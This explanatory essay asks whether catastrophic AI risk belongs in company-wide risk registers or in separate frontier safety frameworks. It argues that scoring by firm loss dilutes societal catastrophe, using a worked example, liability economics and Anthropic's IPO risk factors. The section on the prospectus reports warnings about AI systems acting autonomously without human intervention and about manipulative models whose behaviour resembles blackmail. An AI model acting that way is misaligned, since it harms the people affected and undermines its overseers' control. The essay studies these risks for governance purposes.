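# Catastrophic AI risk in company-wide risk management or in separate safety frameworks

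## What are enterprise risk management and frontier safety frameworks?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the company-wide process for finding, ranking and responding to risks that could keep a company from meeting its objectives. Organisations of every kind use it, from small businesses to government agencies. A frontier safety framework, which is newer and much narrower, is an AI developer's policy for catastrophic risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. It sets out what the developer tests for and what it must do in response to each result.

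A company that builds frontier AI models must decide whether to list the risk of a large-scale catastrophe alongside risks such as lawsuits and power cuts, manage it under separate rules, or connect separate rules to the company-wide list. The choice depends on how enterprise risk management and frontier safety frameworks work and what each counts as a risk.

### How enterprise risk management works

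Two guides supply much of the vocabulary. *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that any organisation can adapt. ISO does not intend it for certification. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private initiative sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. It ties risk closely to strategy, with twenty principles that run from the board's oversight, through the choice of objectives, to reporting on results.

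In both guides, a company first sets its objectives, then asks which events could interfere with them. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the remaining steps as a cycle in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Staff identify the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, rank them, choose a response, and keep monitoring as conditions change.

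The working record of this cycle is the risk register, a list in which each risk has a description, a likelihood, an impact, a response, an owner and a status. Multiplying the two estimates gives a single figure for ranking:

exposure = likelihood × impact

An invented register for a software company shows the arithmetic.

| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Impact | Exposure | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
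| Penalties after a launch in a country with unsettled law | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | Avoid: cancel the launch | General counsel |
| Theft of customer data | 2% | $300 million | $6 million | Transfer: buy insurance | Head of security |
| Week-long failure of the main data centre | 10% | $40 million | $4 million | Reduce: build a second site | Head of infrastructure |
| Price rise by a supplier | 50% | $3 million | $1.5 million | Accept | Head of purchasing |

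Real registers are rarely this exact. Many rate risks on scales such as low, moderate and high. Quinn and colleagues observe that attempts to estimate cybersecurity risk in dollars are often ad hoc.

The response column records what ISO calls risk treatment. Cyber Compliance Watch, a website that summarises security guidance, lists the usual four options as avoidance, mitigation, transfer and acceptance. A company avoids a risk by giving up the activity that creates it, and mitigates a risk by making the event less likely or less damaging. It transfers a risk by passing the cost to someone else, typically an insurer, and accepts a risk by knowingly carrying it. Neither transfer nor acceptance makes the event less likely or less severe.

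A company judges its exposure against its risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders are willing to take in pursuit of its objectives. Leaders state the appetite broadly, and narrower statements of risk tolerance make it specific enough to apply. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption in core hours should last more than five minutes. Staff track key risk indicators, measurable signs that a risk is rising, to see whether the company is nearing a limit.

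Each team keeps its own risk register. At each higher level, staff merge the entries, put them on a common scale and rank them again, so that the board sees a short profile of the largest risks instead of the full inventory. Directors typically weigh each of these risks by its effect on the company's mission, finances and reputation, and set risk appetite and budgets to match. COSO also expects them to challenge management's strategy and approve executives' pay. The ranking matters because, as COSO puts it, "every risk could be considered a request for resources". A risk that ranks low has a weak claim on funding and may never reach the directors.

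Many companies divide this work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in 2020. In the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, the people who make and deliver the product hold first-line roles and are responsible for managing its risks. Second-line staff, such as those in compliance, security and the ERM team, advise and challenge them on those risks. Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board and independently checks whether the company's controls work. Under this model, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board is still part of management, because someone who sets limits and designs controls cannot assess them independently.

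### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a form of risk management. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide it into risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance, and note that ISO 31000 has the same components. A framework differs from other forms of risk management in its narrow scope and the way it turns test results into decisions.

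In a frontier safety framework, a developer lists a few dangers and leaves the rest to other policies. Alaga and colleagues call a risk catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, though they concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, refers to severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. It also looks for three more features: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines provide, a credible path leads to the harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. Most lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, and many add AI systems that act autonomously or automate AI research. Developers use threat models to describe how harm could happen,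 including who might do what with a model and which abilities the model would need.

A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability that, once reached, requires stated safeguards or a halt. Developers set these thresholds for each named risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, reproduces many of them. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. A higher one was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Both describe what a model can do, without quantifying how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of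 the harm itself. Alaga and colleagues present numerical risk thresholds as a possible extension of the frameworks, not as standard practice. One reason, according to the Forum, is that nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often components fail, while AI developers mostly have expert judgement.

Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. A weak test would make a dangerous model look safe, so some developers commit to drawing out a model's full abilities. Developers usually test models during training, before release and after release.

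**Safeguards** are of two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Deployment measures, such as limits on access, keep users from exploiting the dangerous ability.

An "if-then" decision rule connects the parts of a framework. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reached its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. The Forum describes a sequence common to most frameworks, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers closer scrutiny and the developer then judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists, so each developer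 sets its own.

A company uses a risk register to rank risks against each other and decide which ones get attention. In a safety framework, a test result triggers the response, regardless of how the danger ranks among the company's other risks.

### Origin and spread

METR introduced the concept of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more companies joined later.

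By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Besides the three pioneers, the publishers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The documents are less alike than the shared label suggests:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
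| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Commitment to draw out full abilities in tests | 7 |

Three of the twelve have no capability thresholds. Cohere's framework covers risks such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination, which are much closer to ordinary product risks than to catastrophic ones. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to do so.

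### Two definitions of risk

The disagreement over where catastrophic risk belongs starts with two definitions of "risk". ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are those of the organisation that applies the standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

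Suppose a product kills a bystander and the manufacturer pays nothing for it. Under Guide 51 the death counts in full, because the definition makes no reference to the manufacturer, while under ISO 31000 it counts through its effect on the manufacturer's objectives. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event "affecting objectives", so a harm that affects none of them is, formally, not a consequence. The part of a harm that falls on the company and its owners (firm loss) can therefore differ from the whole harm (societal harm), and the ISO 31000 definition does not by itself specify which of the two a company should score.

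The definitions lead to different limits on acceptable risk. In ERM, a firm's leaders choose its risk appetite. Guide 51 uses a standard from outside the firm, defining tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", though it also allows for cost-effectiveness and what is achievable. Guide 51 covers only harm, whereas ISO 31000's concept of risk also includes opportunities, because an effect on objectives can be positive or negative.

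They also differ on how to treat risk. Guide 51 focuses on reducing it, in order of priority, through inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows Guide 51 in this respect, leaving out transfer and acceptance as treatments for frontier AI risk on the grounds that neither reduces harm. For example, if a developer's model helped start a pandemic, insurance might protect the developer's finances but would not make the pandemic smaller.

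ERM can also cover objectives that aren't financial. ISO notes that objectives can have different aspects and categories. An earlier ISO vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces, gave financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples. A developer could adopt the objective that nobody uses its models to cause mass deaths. It would then list such an event in its risk register as one of the most serious failures, whatever it cost the shareholders. COSO also leaves room for non-financial objectives when it asks boards to check that a strategy fits the company's mission and core values.

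The standard permits a societal objective but does not require one, and Quinn and colleagues describe the common purpose of ERM as safeguarding the enterprise's own mission, finances and reputation. Even a company that wrote public safety into its objectives would still set its own risk appetite, and its risk register would still list acceptance and transfer as ordinary responses. A well-chosen objective therefore narrows the gap between the definitions but does not close it. Ziosi and colleagues address the gap by combining the two documents. They take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they regard frontier AI as a field where protecting human life comes first.

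### Three arrangements

Under **full integration**, a company lists the risk of a societal catastrophe in its enterprise risk register. Staff score, rank and report it with the company's other risks, and the company decides what to do about it through its usual process for setting risk appetite and budgets. There is a precedent in sustainability, where *Enterprise Risk Management*, guidance from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, treats environmental, social and governance risks as business risks and concludes that companies should integrate them into strategy and ERM.

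Under **full separation**, only the safety framework covers catastrophic AI risk. The framework has its own staff, thresholds and decision-makers, and its results do not go through the risk register, the budget process or internal audit. Part of the rationale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some dangers, especially those that have not yet appeared. But the Forum does not make a case for full separation. It describes frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny and says that many developers also maintain broader risk policies.

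**A separate framework connected to ERM** has its own thresholds and decision rule, but its findings also go to the enterprise register, the people who set budgets, the auditors and the board. Cybersecurity is a working model for this. In Quinn and colleagues' scheme, specialists keep their own detailed register, and enterprise staff combine its main entries with those from finance, law and other fields.

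The cybersecurity model needs one change before it fits catastrophic AI risk. Quinn and colleagues want specialists to base every stage of their work on how an event would affect the enterprise and its objectives. If those objectives concern only the company's own fortunes, a safety team that followed this advice would describe a danger to the public to the board only as a cost to the company. To avoid that, the team would have to report that a threshold had been crossed, without converting this into a business impact, and include any estimate of the harm to people outside the company.

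## What happens to a societal catastrophe when a company scores it by its own losses?

Under most guidance on risk registers, staff score an event by its effect on the company. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide that COSO commissioned, defines impact as the extent to which an event "might affect the enterprise".

If a company scores a societal catastrophe by its own losses and ranks it with ordinary business risks, the catastrophe can end up below events that do far less harm. This is because nearly all the damage from an event that kills many people or disrupts a whole economy falls on outsiders. Scoring by company losses rarely distorts the ranking of events such as a data centre failure, where the company bears much of the damage itself. The catastrophe's loss of priority, called dilution, is the main objection to fully integrating catastrophic AI risk into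 company-wide risk management.

### Why firm loss has a ceiling

Shareholders have limited liability. When a company cannot pay what it owes, their shares become worthless, but victims normally have no claim on their other property. The most that owners can lose is therefore the company's equity, the market value of all its shares. Call this E. If H is the whole harm from an event and p is its probability in a given year, then:

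expected societal harm = p × H

expected firm loss = p × min(H, E)

The term min(H, E) means the smaller of H and E. As long as H is below E, both lines give the same figure. Once H exceeds E, societal harm keeps rising but firm loss stays at E. If a catastrophe does ten times as much damage as the company is worth, the company gives it one-tenth of the score it would give if it counted everyone's losses.

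The formula assumes that the company pays for all the harm until its money runs out, which may overstate what it would pay. Victims may be unable to prove that a particular model caused their injuries, or a court may find that the developer did nothing unlawful. A small accident can also cost the owners more than the harm itself, for instance if customers leave. The owners cannot lose more than E in any case.

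The idea of this ceiling comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) studied defendants who cannot pay the full damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they have only $30,000 to lose.

In Shavell's model, a person or company chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, where H is the harm an accident causes. But a risk-neutral party that must pay for any accident it causes and has assets of only y will minimise x + p(x)y. If y is smaller than H, extra care reduces the party's expected loss by less than it reduces society's, so the party takes too little care, and with few enough assets it takes none.

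Limited assets also distort a company's decision about whether to take on a risky activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose no more than its assets, so it may build the plant even if its expected harm exceeds its benefits. An AI developer likewise has to decide whether to release a model and how much to spend on safeguards.

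Shavell's ceiling is the assets available to pay victims. The formula uses E, a stock market value that includes the profits investors expect in future. E is the higher ceiling, and for a fast-growing company it can be far more than victims could collect.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has equity of $500 billion. Its staff estimate a 0.2% annual chance that someone will use its model to cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. They also estimate a 20% annual chance of a long service outage costing $10 billion. For simplicity, assume the company bears the full cost of the outage. These figures are invented, but real companies' prospectuses and annual reports show what they tell investors about such risks.

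| | Catastrophe | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 0.2% | 20% |
| Whole harm | $5 trillion | $10 billion |
| Loss to owners | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected societal harm per year | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected firm loss per year | $1 billion | $2 billion |

A company that scores the two events by its own losses rates the catastrophe half as serious as the outage, even though the catastrophe does five times as much harm to society.

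The gap also affects spending on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and halves the probability of the catastrophe. It reduces expected societal harm by $5 billion a year, for a net gain to society of $3 billion. Expected firm loss falls by only $0.5 billion, which leaves the owners $1.5 billion worse off. A manager who compares costs and benefits using the register will reject the safeguard.

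The same would happen to any safeguard that halved the probability and cost between $0.5 billion and $5 billion a year, because it would be worth buying for society but not for the owners. A cheaper safeguard would pass both tests, so scoring by firm loss blocks only the expensive ones.

According to a model by the economist Charles Jones, the US should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Jones counts the value of human lives, and in some of his scenarios the figure exceeds 20% of GDP. His results depend on uncertain assumptions about the danger, and they concern a whole economy, so they do not give a budget for any single company. But counting only its own losses, the developer in the example could not justify spending more than $1 billion a year, even on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely.

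### Different harms with the same score

Once the harm exceeds E, its size no longer affects the score. For the developer in the example, a $1 trillion catastrophe and a $50 trillion catastrophe both count as a $500 billion loss. This removes the financial case for limiting the damage. Suppose an emergency plan would reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion without making the event less likely. The plan would save society $8 billion a year on average but save the owners nothing, because they would lose the whole company either way.

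Some companies summarise their risks with a percentile of possible losses instead of an average. Value at risk at the 99th percentile is the loss that a company should not exceed in 99% of years. If the outage and the catastrophe were the developer's only risks, this figure would be $10 billion, the cost of the outage. The catastrophe would not affect it, because its yearly probability is 0.2% and the measure ignores the worst 1% of years. The figure would be the same if the catastrophe were four times as likely or missing from the register.

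Conditional value at risk, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the standard quantitative measures, does better here. It is the average loss in the worst years, for example the worst 1%. The catastrophe would occur in a fifth of those years, which brings the average firm loss to about $108 billion. That is large enough to get the board's attention, but the ceiling on the firm's losses still excludes most of the harm. With the whole harm included, the average would be about $1 trillion.

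Rating scales create a similar problem for very unlikely events. In Curtis and Carey's illustrative five-point scale, the lowest rating covers anything expected once in 100 years or less often. An event with a 0.2% chance each year, expected once in 500 years, gets a 1, the same rating as an event expected once in a million years. The outage, expected once in five years, gets a 4.

If the company multiplies likelihood ratings by impact ratings, the catastrophe scores 5 even with the maximum impact rating of 5. The outage would score 8 with an impact rating of only 2, which the scale describes as "minor". Curtis and Carey acknowledge that events on the same level can represent very different amounts of risk. They also suggest rating a company's vulnerability and how quickly an event would strike. After the first screening, they suggest a numerical analysis of the most important risks, but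 this helps only if the catastrophe passes the screening.

### Transfer, acceptance and missing data

A company can lower its score without making anyone else safer. Suppose a smaller catastrophe would cost $400 billion, which the developer could pay in full. If insurance covered all of it, the owners would lose only the premium, but the catastrophe would be no less likely unless the insurer also demanded precautions. The same policy would not lower the score for the $5 trillion catastrophe, because the developer would still owe $4.6 trillion, far more than its equity, and its owners would lose everything.

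Putting the dangerous product into a subsidiary with few assets would lower the score even for the larger catastrophe. If the subsidiary were worth $50 billion and the parent company escaped liability, the parent's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $0.1 billion a year. In effect, the parent would have transferred the rest of the risk to the victims without their consent.

Staff could also follow the usual procedure correctly and record the catastrophe as an accepted risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique, risk-bearing capacity, which sets a limit according to how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.2% annual chance of total failure is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which is small relative to its value. Investors in new technology routinely accept much higher chances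 of total failure.

Accepting a risk makes sense when the people who take it also receive the return. In *From Guidance to Action*, a COSO paper on ERM in practice (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a fictional strategist asks colleagues what return they expect for the risk in a new project. Suppose the developer's model earns $3 billion a year. The catastrophe costs the company an expected $1 billion, which leaves its owners $2 billion ahead. But the whole expected harm is $10 billion, so the model is worth releasing only if it benefits everyone else by at least $7 billion. A risk register that records only the company's losses leaves out both the other $9 billion of harm and those benefits.

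Even the probability figure is uncertain, because it rests mainly on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers and governments also each hold only part of the relevant information. Developers know what their models can do, and governments have intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

In the example, the catastrophe would rank above the outage in the firm-loss ranking if its estimated probability rose from 0.2% to just above 0.4%. Experts' estimates could easily differ by more than that. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when companies use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

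Companies also have a reason to prefer low estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that when a high estimate could stop a release, a company can exploit the uncertainty to get the answer it wants. Counting the whole harm would not prevent this. If the developer's staff put the probability at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, expected societal harm would fall to $1 billion a year and the catastrophe would again rank below the outage. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result.

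Leaving the estimate blank can also lead a company to ignore the risk. The finance chief in Luttenton and colleagues' paper, another fictional character, treats a risk as "noise" if nobody can express it as a trade-off relevant to a decision. But he accepts ranges and scenarios, which suit this kind of risk better than a single number. Lawfare similarly argues that policymakers should not ignore an expert estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI just because it is a best guess rather than a calculation from historical data.

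### Counting deaths as well as dollars

Defenders of integration can reply that good risk registers already cover more than money. Curtis and Carey's impact scale includes deaths and injuries among "employees or third parties", along with financial loss, press coverage and legal penalties. The scale rates an event by its worst consequence, so one that killed many people would receive a 5 for impact even if the company paid nothing.

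This answers the strongest version of the dilution argument, in which harm to outsiders doesn't count unless the company also loses something. It does much less to distinguish one disaster from another, because the highest rating is 5. Significant injuries or deaths among a few customers get the same 5 as a million deaths. The low likelihood rating can also still lower the combined score.

A company could fix much of this by extending the scale, with separate levels for 100, 10,000 and a million deaths, and by splitting the lowest likelihood rating into several levels. Regulators of other hazards already use finer scales. Koessler and colleagues describe charts that plot the number of deaths in an accident against how often such accidents occur, which distinguishes large disasters from small ones.

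The company would still have to decide how much to spend. COSO's process includes a cost-benefit analysis when a company chooses its response to a risk. If that analysis counts only the reduction in the firm's losses as a benefit, the $2 billion safeguard fails even when the catastrophe is at the top of the register. The company therefore has to count harm to people when it sets the budget as well as in the register. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis deals poorly with public goods and harms that are hard to quantify, so adding a dollar value for each death would not settle every case.

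Luttenton and colleagues offer a different defence of ERM. They agree that companies often put effort into risk registers and heat maps without changing any decisions, and they want leaders to state which boundaries the company will not cross. A board could treat mass casualties as such a boundary, wherever they rank in the register, and refuse to trade them against revenue. That would avoid dilution, but only because the board had stopped relying on the score. The paper leaves each company to choose its own boundaries, and its stated purpose is to help companies protect and create value.

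### A loss that ends the company

The largest possible loss in the formula is the destruction of the whole company, which few directors would ignore. On any ordinary scale, an event that wipes out the owners' investment gets the top impact rating. Executives would also lose their jobs and reputations, and might be victims of the catastrophe themselves, so they could reasonably give the company's collapse more weight than its expected cost.

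This can change the ranking in the example. If leaders count each dollar lost in a collapse three times, the catastrophe scores $3 billion and ranks above the outage. Halving its probability is then worth $1.5 billion to them, still less than the safeguard's $2 billion cost. They would need to count each dollar four times to break even on the safeguard, and ten times for the catastrophe's score to match the harm to society.

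Extra weight on survival can also work against safety, because a company can collapse for other reasons. Suppose that delaying a release for safety work cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, but makes it 0.5 percentage points more likely that a competitor ruins the company. A company concerned only with its own survival would release the model without the delay. Weighting collapse more heavily wouldn't change that decision, because the extra weight applies to both ways of failing.

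### Making the company pay for more of the harm

Stronger liability law could make companies bear more of the harm from a catastrophe, which would help where a developer now expects to escape payment. Suppose a developer expects courts to hold it liable in only one catastrophe out of four, and expects to lose nothing in the others. Its expected loss is then $0.25 billion a year. Making liability certain would raise this to $1 billion, but larger damages could not raise it further, because the company would have nothing left to pay with.

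The effect of limited assets also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell finds that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care under both rules, but less so under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing.

Suppose the safeguard in the example cost only $0.8 billion a year. Under strict liability, it would save the owners $0.5 billion, so they would reject it. Under negligence, it would save them the full $1 billion if a court would accept it as proper care, so they would buy it. At its original price of $2 billion, they would reject it under both rules. Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) re-examines that assumption. Negligence also has a drawback, since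 a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm its product still causes and may release too many risky products.

The law can also extend liability to other parties. If a parent company or major partner worth $2 trillion were liable along with the developer, the two could lose $2.5 trillion between them. Their expected loss would be $5 billion a year, and halving the probability would save them $2.5 billion, enough to justify the $2 billion safeguard. Shavell notes that this works only to the extent that the other party has its own assets at stake and can control what the first party does. He also considers criminal penalties, which could deter executives who have little more to lose financially, although they are costly for society to impose.

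Compulsory insurance could, in principle, close the gap completely. A fair premium for covering the whole $5 trillion would be $10 billion a year, equal to the expected societal harm. If the insurer could see that the developer had installed the safeguard, it would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the developer would save $5 billion by spending $2 billion.

Few companies in this position would buy such a policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses their owners would never bear. Requiring them to buy it would not always make them more careful. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance improves incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and weakens them when they cannot. If the premium stayed at $10 billion with or without the safeguard, the fully insured developer would gain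 nothing from installing it, whereas without insurance it would gain $0.5 billion. Insurers can check physical safety devices more easily than the training and conduct of staff. An AI insurer could probably verify limits on who has access to a model, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had tested the model thoroughly.

A law could instead require developers to own enough assets to pay for any harm they might cause. That would exclude companies that can pay the expected cost of their activities but not the cost of the worst accident. For example, a developer able to pay an expected cost of $10 billion a year would have to stop work because it did not have $5 trillion to pay for the worst accident.

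The size of the harm also limits insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the United States insures against terrorism. Private insurers pay the initial claims, and the federal government pays most of the rest above a threshold. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion. The losses in the invented AI catastrophe are about twenty times as large.

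Public support would make insurance easier to sell, but it could bring back the ceiling on the losses that a developer takes into account. If insurers covered the first $300 billion of an AI catastrophe and the government covered the rest, a fair premium would be $0.6 billion a year, less than the $1 billion that the developer's owners stood to lose without insurance. The government could charge developers for its share, at prices that reflected their safeguards. After an attack, the terrorism programme instead recovers some or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance policies.

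Catastrophe bonds would spread the risk among investors, who earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes varying the interest rate by developer, so that safer companies would pay less. As with insurance, this incentive to be safer would depend on whether outsiders could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. An AI disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors who own both could lose on both.

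### Official estimates of the cost

Governments could also supply some of the figures that companies lack. The US Treasury has collected data on terrorism risk from insurers every year since 2016. It also asks them to estimate their losses in an invented attack. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The whole terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

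Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would give developers a harm estimate from people who do not profit from releasing the model, and insurers are used to making such estimates with money at stake. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes may be harder to model than terrorist attacks, because they could be global and one disaster could set off others.

Such an exercise would help developers estimate H more than p. The terrorism scenarios estimate the cost of an attack but not its probability, so developers would still need their own estimates of p. A better figure for H also wouldn't change a score based on the firm's own losses. If the official estimate were $5 trillion, the developer in the example would still enter $500 billion in its register.

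## What do companies' filings to investors show?

AI developers do not normally publish their risk registers, so outsiders cannot see how a company scores the risk of a catastrophe. The closest public evidence is in filings to investors, where companies must describe what could go wrong. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time registers the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The form contains the prospectus, which includes a section on "risk factors".

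Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warns potential shareholders that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

### How much of the prospectus is about risk

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, or about 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, a competitor that listed its shares earlier in 2026, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

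A section's length is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes catastrophic risk. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Many of Anthropic's pages also cover ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff, local opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

Some investors and journalists had seen a draft in September. About 80 of its 261 pages were on risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. That is about 31%, so the public version has more pages on risk but a slightly smaller share. The draft already included the warning about existential risk. Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential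 risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

### From harm to humanity to harm to the business

In several of the risk factors, Anthropic names a danger to the public and then explains how it could hurt the company. For example, Anthropic warns that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It says this could make safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm more likely, and "could adversely affect our business".

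Only the first of those three consequences involves possible injury to people outside the company, and Anthropic does not say how many people an incident might hurt. Regulatory intervention is on the list because it could cost the company money, but it might also prevent a public disaster. A company that scores risks by its own losses can therefore count a measure as harmful even when it reduces harm to society.

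Another risk factor concerns AI systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic adds that its business could suffer even if its own models were not responsible, because a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation, provoke a public backlash and lead to sweeping regulation. This gives each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, but that reason comes from the business it could lose, regardless of how many people are harmed.

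Anthropic also warns of manipulative models, including ones whose behaviour resembles blackmail. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company says that the mere perception of manipulation could expose it to regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and reputational damage, even if no one is harmed.

The broadest warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised this concern. It also tells investors that its business would suffer if bad actors did damage with its models or if its safeguards failed to stop them. Shareholders would lose their entire investment if humanity went extinct, as they would in an ordinary bankruptcy.

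Most of the consequences Anthropic spells out for investors are commercial, but some of its wording describes harm to society directly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". That sentence mentions no harm to Anthropic, and it shows that the company recognises AI could harm people who have no stake in it.

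None of these warnings includes a probability or an estimate of the damage. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His figure would not fit directly into a risk register, which needs the probability of a defined event over a defined period. But it shows that he is willing to estimate the danger in public, while investors are told only that it "could" happen.

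### Commercial pressures in the same document

The prospectus also describes risks that could push Anthropic to release models sooner. The company says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, which could force it to repay debts early and endanger its access to computing power.

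If Anthropic delayed a model by six months for safety work, it would lose revenue from that model but still owe the minimum payments. Staff could estimate this cost fairly easily from contracts and sales forecasts. It would be much harder to estimate how much the delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and a score based on the company's own losses would leave out most of that benefit anyway.

The prospectus shows that a frontier developer could realistically face the conflict in the earlier worked example, though it does not establish that Anthropic scores delays this way.

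### Anthropic's warning about insurance

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers may also lack the expertise, since they have little experience with such risks.

Anthropic also says that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. This would result in "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company is warning about its own losses, not those that victims would bear if the damage were more than it could pay.

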